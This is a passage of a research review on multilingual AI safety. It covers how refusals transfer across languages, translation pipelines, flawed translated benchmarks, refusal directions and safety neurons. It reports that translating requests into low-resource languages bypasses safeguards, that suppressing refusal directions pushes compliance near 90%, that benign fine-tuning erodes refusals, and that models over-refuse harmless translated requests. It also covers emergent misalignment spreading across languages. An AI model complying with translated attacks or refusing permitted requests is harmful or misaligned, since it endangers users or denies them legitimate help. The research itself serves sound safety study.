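Training on more languages did not prevent the problem either. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller models to imitate the answers OpenAI's o1-mini gave to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They tested the models on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages, six of which were not in the training data. Gemma 2 2B's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 5.0% to an average of 19.7% over several runs, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 5.7%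 to 8.6%. Llama 3 8B's ASR showed no clear change overall. It fell by 2 or 3 points in two of the unseen languages, Swahili and Javanese, which is too little to show reliable transfer.

The answers themselves may have been part of the problem. A classifier model labelled 57% of them simple refusals and 33% "boundary" answers, which discussed a sensitive subject carefully without giving harmful help. Zhang and colleagues suspected that a small model imitating boundary answers learns to engage with dangerous requests but not to stop where o1-mini does. When they removed these answers, ASR fell below its starting level for two of the models, which supports this explanation. Even then, training left the models somewhat worse at solving maths problems.

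### Harmless training can weaken refusals unevenly

Many companies adapt a finished model to their own work by training it on data unrelated to safety. A Portuguese firm might train a model on customer service conversations, then check in English whether it still refuses harmful requests. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) shows why that check could mislead the firm.

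Researchers generated 1,000 harmless English examples, checked them by hand and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They trained six small models on each language separately, with three runs per setting. They tested every model on 440 harmful requests in English and in its training language. Native speakers corrected the translated requests.

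Gemma 3 4B hardly changed when it was trained and tested in English. Training in other languages generally made it safer when tested in English, but after Portuguese training it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Portuguese training made the smaller Gemma 3 1B less safe in both languages, raising its attack success rate (ASR) from 18% to 60% in Portuguese and from 30% to 72% in English.

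The effects were not all in the same direction. The smallest Qwen model usually gave fewer harmful answers after training, but it also became less willing to answer harmless requests, so it had probably deteriorated. Most models had between 0.6 and 4 billion weights, and the main experiments used fairly aggressive training. Gentler training still raised Gemma 3 1B's ASR in Portuguese to 43%. The Irish and Tagalog results are less certain because Hawkins and colleagues translated answers back into English for scoring, and only 74% of those translations were accurate in a sample. This does not affect the central result in Portuguese, where 94% were accurate.

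A model can also become less safe in a language that is missing from the new data. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) trained Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic classifier then flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%, but found no clear change in English. When they replaced the Korean examples with more English and Chinese ones, the Korean rate still rose to about 18%. Random weight changes of the same size had no such effect, so the cause was something the model learned from the data.

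Nikkumbh and colleagues also checked how much of this rise was real by having three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which came from the trained model. All three found a rise in harmful answers, but it was only about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier's results indicated. The classifier also flagged more of the model's Korean answers to harmless questions after training, so its results probably partly reflected a change in style. Studies that score answers only with classifiers, including RefusEU, could contain similar errors.

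Nikkumbh and colleagues took 47 of the original model's refusals, 13 of them in Korean, and added five copies of each to the harmless training data. This limited the rise in harmful Korean answers better than a method that adjusts each training step to protect refusals, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

Harmful behaviour learned from English data can spread further than refusals do. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* trained Tiny Aya models on such examples in English and tested them in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. The bad behaviour appeared in all eight languages and was strongest in those whose internal representations overlapped most with a direction in the model's activations associated with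 the misbehaviour.

If refusals and harmful behavior transfer between languages through similar shared representations, the languages that gain most from English safety training may also be the most affected by training on harmful English examples. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on English refusals and another on the harmful examples, then checking whether the same languages change most in both.

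## Translating requests and test sets through a pivot

A developer who can't get a model to refuse reliably in Bengali can translate each request at run time, so that the model judges and answers it in English. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes such pipelines as widely used. Researchers also depend on translation to test models. For the joint exercise by government AI safety institutes, testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Both uses work only if a harmful request is still harmful after translation.

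### What each step can lose

Suppose a woman in Kolkata receives a threatening message from someone she used to live with. She pastes it into a chatbot and asks in Bengali what she should do.

The first step translates her request into English. Bengali has three words for "you": *apni* is respectful, *tumi* is familiar, and *tui* is for children and close friends, or for insulting someone. If the message uses *tui* as an insult, the English "you" doesn't show this. Bengali pronouns also don't distinguish "he" from "she", so the translation system may have to guess the sender's gender. Translating from Polish can instead lose the writer's gender, because a woman's *zgubiłam* and a man's *zgubiłem* both become "I lost".

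Slang can lose its meaning in translation. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found a Chinese test item that should have asked about drugging someone's drink but asked about secretly drinking it. That error arose in translation from English, but a system translating into English could make a similar one with Bengali slang. A classifier can also miss the significance of a local reference that was translated correctly. For example, a classifier trained on American examples may not treat a stranger's Aadhaar number, India's national identity number, as private.

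In the second step, a classifier or the model itself decides whether the English request is harmful. It applies the standard it learned in English, even if the translation is perfect. For example, it would judge a Danish parent's question about smacking by that standard.

A request in Bengali suggests that the user lives in India or Bangladesh, but translating it into English removes that clue. Without it, the model's English answer could give a woman in Kolkata the number of an American helpline.

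The final step translates the answer into Bengali. The system has to choose one of the three words for "you", and the English answer doesn't show which one fits. If it were translating into Polish, it would often have to guess whether the user is a man or a woman. Because this step comes after the safety check, no later check will catch an error that makes safe advice dangerous, such as dropping "not" from "do not meet this person alone".

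### When the pipeline helps

Translation is most useful when a model refuses reliably in English but understands the user's language poorly, which is common with small models and low-resource languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared models' answers to unsafe prompts in ten African languages with their answers to English translations of the same prompts. Two automatic detectors both counted more refusals in English. Some of the gap measured by the first detector came from the detector itself, because the second counted more refusals in the African languages than the first did, perhaps partly because it could process longer texts without cutting them off.

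*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that the refusal rate of GPT-4o mini, an older small model, was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. Low rates of harmful responses in Yoruba often meant that a model had not understood the request, so translation might also help Yoruba speakers get useful answers to harmless questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, understood Yoruba well and had a low attack success rate in the language, so a translation pipeline would help a model like that much less.

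Translation can also help systems that apply one confidence cut-off to every language. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) studied automated systems that act on a request only when a model is confident enough in its own answer. Of the requests that one model, gpt-6-luna, answered correctly, the system handled 72% in English but 51% in Swahili. Translating the inputs narrowed such gaps. A safety classifier with a single cut-off could have the same problem, though the study was not about safety.

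The main argument against the pipeline is still that the safety decision depends on the translation. Liang and colleagues also warn that translation errors carry over into later steps and that the extra steps require more computation.

Translation errors also affect classifiers that read many languages directly. Sabadin and colleagues note that recent ones cover 17 or 119 languages, but their multilingual training data relies substantially on machine-translated English safety data. A single bad translation probably matters less in training data, where it is one example among many, than in a translation pipeline, where it can decide what happens to a user's request.

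A pipeline that translates only the user's message also leaves web pages in other languages untranslated, which can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested this with harmful requests and pages in English or in translation. Closed models refused 49.1% of the time with English pages and 43.2% with translated ones. Some of the lost refusals may not have become harmful answers, since 9% of the answers based on translated pages mentioned difficulty with the language. Refusals did not fall among open models with 27 to 31 billion weights.

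### Separating the model, the request and the language

A model may have a high ASR on a test translated into Bengali because it is generally unsafe, because it handles Bengali badly, or because the translation changed the requests. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* tries to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Here the models are the students, and a safe answer counts as correct.

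The study used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in English with translations into nine other languages. The researchers sent each request ten times in each language to 61 model configurations, which produced about 1.9 million responses. The configurations covered 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, since the researchers ran most models at several randomness settings. GPT-5.2 scored the responses. On a sample of 300, its safe or unsafe labels matched those of two human evaluators 93% and 97% of the time.

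The probability of a safe answer is:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with zero becoming 50%. Four of the quantities matter most:

- θ is the model's general ability to answer safely.
- β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ is how much harder requests in general are in the target language.
- τ is how much harder this particular request is in that language than the other quantities predict.

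The remaining two parameters are adjustments. α measures how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones, and δ accounts for a model being unusually safe or unsafe in one language. γ, τ and δ are all zero for English because it is the reference language.

As an invented example, take α = 1 and δ = 0, and suppose a model with θ = 2 receives a request with β = 0.5. In English the difference is 1.5, so the chance of a safe answer is about 82%. If γ is 0.3 for Bengali and τ is 1.2 for this request, the difference falls to zero and the chance to 50%. ASR would show only that the model became less safe. In the formula, most of the change comes from τ, which is specific to this request, so a researcher would know to check its translation first.

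The division between γ and τ is approximate. It relies on 40 requests that the researchers selected because a statistical test suggested they were about equally difficult, relative to other requests, in every language.

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. With only one setting per model, English was the least safe for 6 of the 16 models. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

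The difference was large for Grok, which gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Poor comprehension doesn't explain this, because only about 2% of the audited Grok answers showed that the model had misunderstood the request. Translating Bengali requests into English could therefore have made these Grok models less safe.

The researchers doubt that this pattern arises because requests written in English work better in English, since the same requests produced the opposite pattern in other model families. English was also the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations on a second test set, XSafety. But XSafety's requests were also originally written in English, so requests written by Bengali speakers could still give a different result.

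### Bad translations, and good translations of American requests

Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of MultiJail's translated requests. They judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, even though the dataset was supposed to contain native translations. The table shows four of the worst errors.

| Subject of the English request | Subject after translation | Language | Answers scored as safe |
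|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-wiring a car | Warming up a car | Bengali | 43% |
| Selling drugs to children | Selling medicine to children | Bengali | 70% |
| Using nuclear weapons on a country | Letting a country build nuclear weapons | Bengali | 69% |
| Drugging someone's drink | Secretly drinking someone's drink | Chinese | 91% |

More than half of the answers to the Bengali question about the car counted as unsafe, although the question was harmless as written. Some models may have guessed the original meaning, and GPT-5.2 may have mislabelled other answers. Either way, the score is a poor measure of how safely models respond to Bengali speakers who want to steal a car.

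Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so such errors probably affect a few extreme results much more than the overall pattern. Those extremes can still shape conclusions about whole categories. For example, the researchers report that theft had the highest average τ among the 100 most extreme combinations of request and language, but at least seven of the 18 theft entries in that group were the same question about hot-wiring a car, in different languages.

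Automatic quality scores are a weak safeguard against this. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) machine-translated 199 harmful prompts into five Indian languages and checked them with COMET-Kiwi, a program that scores translations from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.866 and varied little between languages. But in the item-response study, COMET-Kiwi's scores correlated only weakly with native speakers' ratings (0.29 in Bengali, 0.27 in Thai and 0.10 in Chinese), so a high average can't establish that every harmful request stayed harmful.

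Some requests had a large τ even though native speakers rated their translations as perfect. The speakers examined 30 of these and found a possible cultural or conceptual gap in 12. One was a Bengali request for the Social Security number of a named American. Exposing this number can lead to identity theft, but India and Bangladesh don't issue it, so a model may have seen few Bengali texts that treat it as sensitive. This could explain why models handled the request less safely than expected from their general performance in Bengali. Because the speakers examined only 30 requests, the researchers call such gaps a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

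### Ten models in 79 languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested far more languages, comparing ten widely used models' answers in English with their answers to the same requests translated into 78 low-resource languages. The bypass rate is the share of requests a model answered safely in English that it answered unsafely in another language. If a model answers 80 of 100 requests safely in English and gives unsafe answers to 24 of those 80 in another language, its bypass rate in that language is 30%. Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

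This measure excludes requests that already got unsafe answers in English, which keeps a model's general weaknesses from inflating the result. But it can't show when a model is safer in the other language, so Grok's better results in Bengali would not appear. Chance can also raise the rate, because models sometimes refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next, even when both attempts are in English.

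Bypass rates were highest in broadly the same language families for all the models. Migone reports that this shared pattern is confounded with degenerate translations, meaning output too broken to work as a translation. If translations into one family were often garbled, every model would receive the same garbled text, and all of them could appear unsafe in the same languages. The pattern therefore may not mean that safety training transfers poorly to those languages.

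A broken translation can also bias the result in either direction. A model might produce irrelevant text, which counts as safe, or miss the harmful intent and answer a request it would otherwise have refused. Translation problems don't explain all the results, though. The models differed in which families they had the most trouble with, and these differences remained after every control Migone applied.

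The results are a poor basis for choosing the safest model. Migone calculated bypass rates from the same model answers using three methods that should estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method.

Migone is a vice-president of Welo Data, which supplies AI training data. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) appears to describe the same study, with 210,000 model-prompt pairs, and presents translation as an easy way past safeguards that seem robust in English. A Welo Data press release (2026) adds that the rate of unsafe answers about hate and discrimination rose from below 10% in English to 40–50% in several low-resource languages. Hate speech depends heavily on exact wording, and people often disagree about it, so these figures are especially hard to interpret unless native speakers have checked the translations and answers.

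### What translated tests show about local harms

Translated tests can reveal that a model protects against the same harms less well in some languages than in others. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) put the same 75 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages, for a total of 35 out of 375. When the researchers kept only requests on which two translation systems roughly agreed, no language's rate of unsafe answers changed by more than 2.4 percentage points. The study's statistical test probably overstates the certainty of the result, because it pools the same 75 requests across five languages, but all five had more unsafe answers than English.

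The 9.3% rate is much lower than the 79% that Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 when they translated unsafe prompts into low-resource languages for GPT-4. The *Translational Note* suggests that multilingual safety training has improved since then. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the difference between their rates doesn't measure how much the training has improved.

The *Translational Note* also treats its figures as a lower bound, on the grounds that English-centred safety classifiers do worse when prompts are fully adapted to African settings. But the effect of localisation varied by model in *How I Aligned Your Model*, which compared translated requests with versions that used local names and objects. The local versions raised the ASR of Apertus-8B, an open model, in all eight example languages, but lowered it for three other leading models in most of those languages.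 A translated test can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than a localised test would.

Translated tests of over-refusal have a similar problem. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), one model refused 6.4% of harmless requests from XSTest in English but 13.0% to 23.7% in eleven other languages. Some of these requests contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. In a language where people would say "close" or "stop", a literal translation sounds more violent than what a native speaker would write. This unnatural wording could cause some of the extra refusals.

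Even an accurate translation keeps the original writers' judgements about what is harmful. GPT-5.2 scored MultiJail answers in all ten languages against one policy, whose rules include refusing to give unqualified medical, legal or financial advice in high-stakes situations. The test did not measure whether Bengali or Thai speakers wanted that rule. When GPT-5.2 rated the English requests by their wording alone, it classed 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly open to a benign reading. In one of these, the user asks how to stop criminals from using their credit card. A refusal is scored as safe, even though it denies the user useful advice.

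A translated test leaves out local harms missing from the original list, as with smacking in the Danish example. The Social Security request can show that a model protects an American's private information less well when someone asks in Bengali, but not whether it protects an Indian's Aadhaar number. Testing for that risk has to start with someone who knows which numbers Indians need to keep private.

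## Whether a model represents harm the same way in every language

A model that answers a Bengali request without a translation system may still process it partly in representations close to English. If it also represents harm this way, teaching it to refuse harmful requests in English could protect Bengali speakers without any Bengali safety data, and could also carry English judgements about what is harmful into Bengali. Researchers have measured models' activations on harmful requests in many languages to study closely whether refusal transfers. They have paid much less attention to whether those judgements transfer too.

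### English words and English-like concepts

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 2, a family of open models whose training text was about 90% English. These models process text in a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's activations determine the next word. A technique called the logit lens converts the activations of earlier layers into words, as if the model had stopped there. In one task, the models translated a word such as the French *fleur* into Chinese. In the largest model, the logit lens showed no clear answer for the first 40 of 80 layers. The English word, "flower", was more probable in the next 30 layers, and the Chinese word was more probable only in the last ten.

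Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model works with abstract concepts in its middle layers, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. On this view, English is a pivot for meaning rather than for vocabulary. The researchers consider it too simple to say that the model first translates the word into English, because much of the information in those layers had no bearing on which word came next.

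Suppose a Danish parent asks a model about smacking, and the logit lens shows the English word "violence" in the middle layers. The word could simply be the nearest English label for the Danish concept *vold*, which covers smacking. It could also reflect an English-like concept, which would be a bigger safety problem because the model might then treat smacking as discipline even when the whole conversation is in Danish. The Llama 2 tests can't show which explanation is right, since they used words such as "flower" and "snow", which mean much the same in every language.

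*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) examined whole sentences from four newer models. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its middle layers before the French nouns. English equivalents did not appear first for small grammatical words such as *du* and *le*. In Mandarin, they appeared first for 41% of words in Aya 23, a model trained on 23 languages, and 71% in Gemma 2, which was trained mainly on English.

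Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals by strengthening an internal direction associated with each topic. Directions derived from English generally worked better than those derived from the output language, even when the models were writing in French or Mandarin. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone provides, because it shows that the English-like representations affect what the models write.

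However, a model's internal words need not be English. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports that 52.6% of the words decoded from an audio model's middle layers were English and 38.5% were Chinese, even though the recordings and prompts were in English.

Models may also develop shared concepts largely regardless of the mix of languages in their training, according to 2025 work cited in *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026). But in *Double Trouble* (2026), adding a second language changed how models placed English concepts relative to one another. The study compared 40 models, some trained on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages, and the changes were larger than the differences between English-only models. So English probably also shifts the concepts of languages with far less training text, though the study did not measure this.

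*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that when models reason in languages with more training data, their activations stay closer to those for English than when they reason in languages with less. English safety training might therefore transfer more easily to French than to Swahili.

### The refusal direction in 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether refusals use a shared representation too. They calculated the refusal direction as a difference of means:

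refusal direction = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests

Suppose a model's activations contained two numbers instead of thousands. In English, the averages are (5, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, so the direction from harmless to harmful is (4, 0). In Danish, the averages are (4, 6) and (1, 6), so the direction is (3, 0). The two directions are parallel because the second number, which depends on the language, cancels out in the subtraction. Researchers measure how closely directions align with cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

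Wang and colleagues built PolyRefuse by translating English collections of harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages with Google Translate. When they suppressed the English refusal direction in a range of models, compliance (the share of harmful requests a model does not refuse) rose substantially in every language. Suppressing directions from German, Chinese and Thai had much the same effect, typically bringing compliance in other languages close to 90% or higher. Strengthening a direction lowered compliance. In Gemma 2 9B, strengthening the English direction cut it to zero in most languages.

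English therefore seems to have no special status for refusals in these finished models, although it did for the topic directions that Schut and colleagues tested. But the refusals could still have originated in English. If developers used mostly English data to teach a model to refuse, and the model came to rely on the same mechanism in its other languages, researchers would find the same parallel directions.

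The exception was Yoruba, in which Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests, compared with 1.9% in English. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma lowered its compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%. Wang and colleagues attribute failures outside English to the activations for harmful and harmless requests lying too close together. Their measure of this separation only partly supports that explanation. In Llama, separation was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), although the model refused nearly all harmful requests in German.

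### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the set, so it could have been a special case. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) therefore added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik, and repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Compliance | Compliance after adding the English direction | Separation of harmful and harmless requests |
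|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | about 1% | 0.17 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.09 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | about 41% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | about 43% | 0.07 |

Compliance differs from ASR because it also includes irrelevant answers, which count as failures to refuse. In Belarusian, for example, the ASR was only about 16%. Earlier work on English found that adding a refusal direction also makes a model refuse harmless requests, and Ivanova reports this test only for harmful ones. The drop after adding the English direction therefore shows that this direction can trigger refusals in Bashkir, but not that it helps the model tell harmful Bashkir requests from harmless ones.

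How well directions transferred to English depended on the language they came from. Suppressing the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English to 93%, nearly as much as suppressing the English direction did, while suppressing the Bashkir direction left English compliance almost unchanged at 6%. Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusals in any language she tested. This seems too strong for Tajik, since suppressing its direction raised compliance in Belarusian from about 25% to 72%.

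The Bashkir direction may also have looked weak because Ivanova compared the languages at layer 30, where the English direction worked best. The Bashkir direction most resembled the English one at around layers 35 to 40. Poor translation is another possible cause. Ivanova checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir. Garbled requests would make the model less likely to refuse and would blur the averages that define the direction.

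### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might answer a harmful Swahili request because it doesn't represent the request as harmful, or because it represents the harm but still fails to refuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tried to distinguish these two causes. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba.

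Aziz and colleagues then calculated a single harm direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, even where the model rarely refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages.

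The invented Danish example shows how this could cause failures. If the model refuses only when the first number is above 4.5, it refuses the average harmful request in English, at 5, but answers the average harmful request in Danish, at 4. The Danish request is still far from the harmless average of 1, so a lower cut-off for Danish would fix the problem. The example also partly reconciles the two explanations, because harmful and harmless requests can lie closer together than in English, as Wang and colleagues found, and still be distinguishable.

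Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language to adjust the cut-off, then strengthened the harm signal for requests above it. Refusals of harmful requests rose to 67%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 10% to 13%. But in about two-thirds of Qwen's remaining failures, the model answered even though the method had correctly identified the request as harmful and strengthened the signal, so the cut-off was not the only problem.

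The harmful and harmless requests in PolyRefuse come from different collections, so a direction that separates them may partly reflect differences in subject or style. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) reduced this problem by pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one. They studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. In its middle layers, the harm directions for English and five Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so they were nearly parallel.

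Sarvam-30B sends each piece of text through a few of its 128 specialised subnetworks, called experts. In a middle layer, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also among the top ten for each Indian language. By the last layer, the overlap had fallen to zero to two experts. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this drop is why a model can detect harm in Tamil and still fail to refuse. They found a similar drop in a Qwen model, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English.

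Evidence from Sarvam-30B also connects these results to latent English. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, and 90–95% of the characters in its reasoning about Indian-language requests were basic Latin letters and punctuation. The logit lens showed English words such as "harmful" and "unfortunately" in its middle layers. The model thus seems to decide whether to refuse an Indian-language request largely in English terms, but that doesn't establish whose standard of harm it applies.

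### Literal and localised prompts in African languages

Translated requests may also sound unlike anything a native speaker would write. To study this, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoDNA, a dataset in Hausa, Twi, Amharic and Swahili. It is based on Do-Not-Answer, an English set of harmful requests. Native speakers corrected a machine translation of each request, then wrote a second version that kept the harmful intent but used local references and phrasing.

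Oppong and colleagues measured how much of the English refusal direction appears in each of the other languages:

retained share = (English direction · target direction) / (English direction · English direction)

The dot means to multiply matching numbers and add the results. In the invented example, the Danish direction (3, 0) retains 12/16, or 75%, of the English direction (4, 0). In the real models, the retained share was below 10% for almost every combination of model and language. Several values were negative, which means harmful requests in those languages lay slightly further from the English harmful side than harmless requests in the same languages did. The clear exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27% for both literal and localised requests.

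These figures are much worse than those of Aziz and colleagues, who could still separate harmful from harmless requests in Swahili and Amharic. One reason may be that Aziz and colleagues combined ten languages and picked the most effective layer for each model, while the main LoDNA figures use only English and layer 16 for every model. The Bashkir results suggest that the choice of layer can matter a lot. The prompts also differed. But the two studies agree on one point, since Llama refused 39% of harmful requests in Swahili and only 10% in Amharic in the tests by Aziz and colleagues.

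Localising the requests made little difference to how the models represented harm. The directions for literal and localised requests had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 in every case. Part of this similarity comes from the method, because both directions are calculated by subtracting the same average for harmless requests. Averages can also hide differences between individual prompts. The small differences were inconsistent. Localised requests in Hausa and Twi usually matched the English direction less well than literal ones, but in Qwen2.5 the localised Amharic requests matched it better.

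Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models don't have a universal representation of harm that covers these four languages. They describe their evidence as correlational, and two problems make the conclusion less certain. The models split Amharic words into many fragments, which may distort the activations before any judgement about harm. The models were also small (7 to 8 billion weights) and often wrote poorly in these languages. Poor comprehension can't explain every failure, though, because Mistral understood one harmful request in Swahili and answered it in fluent Swahili.

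### Neurons and pathways shared with English

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for the parts of a model that produce refusals. In Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, they identified "safety neurons", small components that matter much more for harmful requests than for ordinary ones. They called a neuron "shared" if it was a safety neuron in both English and another language. Shared neurons made up less than 0.3% of the total, and the models tended to be safer in languages that had more of them.

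Disabling the shared neurons raised Qwen's average ASR in languages other than English from 18% to 28% on a translated test, and Llama's from 34% to 41%. Disabling the same number of random neurons changed almost nothing. Disabling all of a language's safety neurons had a much larger effect, raising Qwen's ASR from 16% to 41% across all the languages tested, including English, although Zhang, Xie and colleagues call the damage from the shared neurons comparable. Neurons outside the overlap therefore probably matter too.

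*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extended this work from single neurons to pathways that connect them across layers, in ten languages. Again, languages that shared more safety pathways with English were safer. Disabling the shared pathways raised Qwen's attack success rate from 33% to 92%. Unexpectedly, disabling all the safety pathways, including the shared ones, raised it only to 83%. The size of such an effect is therefore a poor guide to how much a pathway normally contributes.

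Both groups then improved safety by training only the components they had identified. Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained Llama's English safety neurons on harmful requests and refusals in several languages. Bengali's ASR fell from around 70% to about 15% or less on two tests, even when they left Bengali out of the training data. But much of the benefit came from the multilingual examples. On one test, training the same number of random neurons cut Llama's average ASR from 30.2% to 5.2%, while training the safety neurons cut it to 0.2%.

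Neither study can show that English is a natural centre for safety, because both define "shared" as shared with English. A neuron that supports refusals in Bengali and Nepali but not in English wouldn't count as shared. Comparing every pair of languages would show whether English has the largest overlap with the others. These methods make English the standard by design, as do training penalties that pull a model's representations of different languages together. Zhang, Xie and colleagues acknowledge a risk of "enforcing anglocentric safety norms on diverse cultures" and call for cultural checks.

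### Harms that the English collections leave out

Because the refusal-direction studies used translated requests, they also miss local harms. Thai law makes it a crime to insult the king, but a request for such an insult could appear in the Thai data only if an English collection contained one. One harmful Bashkir request in Ivanova's data is for a defamatory article claiming that an American president is addicted to heroin. A common direction shows that a model handles translated requests similarly in several languages, but it isn't evidence that the model does the same for local harms.

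LoDNA has better wording but the same limitation, since most of its localised requests keep the harms from the English original. Aziz and colleagues came closer to testing local harms by applying their classifiers to IndoSafety, a culturally grounded set of requests in Indonesian languages. The best classifier for Gemma scored 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. One for Llama scored 56%, or 71% after calibration with a single example. A harm direction learned from translated requests can therefore work in a local setting, at least in Gemma. But these averages don't separate local versions of shared harms, such as fraud involving an Indonesian bank, from harms that only Indonesians would recognise.

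A direct test would score those kinds of harm separately. In the Danish example, researchers could compare three requests written by Danes: one for help forging a deed, one from an 18-year-old for a cocktail recipe, and one from a parent for advice on smacking. If the cocktail request scored high on the harm direction and the smacking request scored low, the model would be applying American boundaries in Danish. The opposite result would suggest that it had learned Danish boundaries, perhaps from Danish text in pretraining. If the smacking request scored just below the cut-off for refusal, a few dozen examples labelled by Danes might be enough to correct the model's behaviour.

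## Training objectives that hold other languages to an anchor

Adding translated refusals to the training data gives a model answers to copy in each language. Several newer methods instead use the model's own behaviour in English as the target. Each trains the model to reduce a loss, a number that is lowest when the model does what its developers count as correct. The loss formula therefore shows how the model is meant to behave in Bengali or Swahili, and where the method relies on judgements made in English.

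### Matching the strength of the English preference

A model that refuses reliably in English also tends to find safe English answers much more probable than harmful ones. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured this preference with a "reward gap":

gap = log p(safe answer) / length of safe answer − log p(harmful answer) / length of harmful answer

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, and length is counted in tokens, the pieces of text that a model predicts one at a time. Dividing by length keeps long answers from seeming improbable only because of their length. On 100 safety questions, Llama 3.1 8B had an average gap of 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali. A typical token of the safe English answer was almost five times as probable as a typical token of the harmful one (e^1.58 ≈ 4.9), while in Bengali the two were about equally probable. The ASR was 9%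 in English and 55% in Bengali.

MPO, short for multilingual reward gap optimisation, trains the model until the gap in each target language matches the English one:

loss = (β × target gap − English gap)² + (change in the model's activations for the English request)²

The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the model. The scaling factor β is set to 1 for Llama. If the Bengali gap is 0.04, the first term is (0.04 − 1.58)², or about 2.4. The term reaches zero when the Bengali gap is 1.58. The second term discourages changes to how the model processes English.

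The preference pairs, which determine which answer is better, originate in English. Zhao and colleagues took harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English dataset, had the model write refusals in English, and translated both with Google Translate. The frozen model's behaviour in English determines how much better the safe answer should be.

The English gap also sets an upper limit for the other languages. Suppose that for the parent's question about smacking, a model has a gap of 0.2 in English and 1.0 in Danish. The first term is then 0.64, and training reduces it by weakening the Danish preference for the safe answer. According to an appendix to the paper, training would preserve or enlarge a gap larger than the English one, but minimising a squared difference shrinks it.

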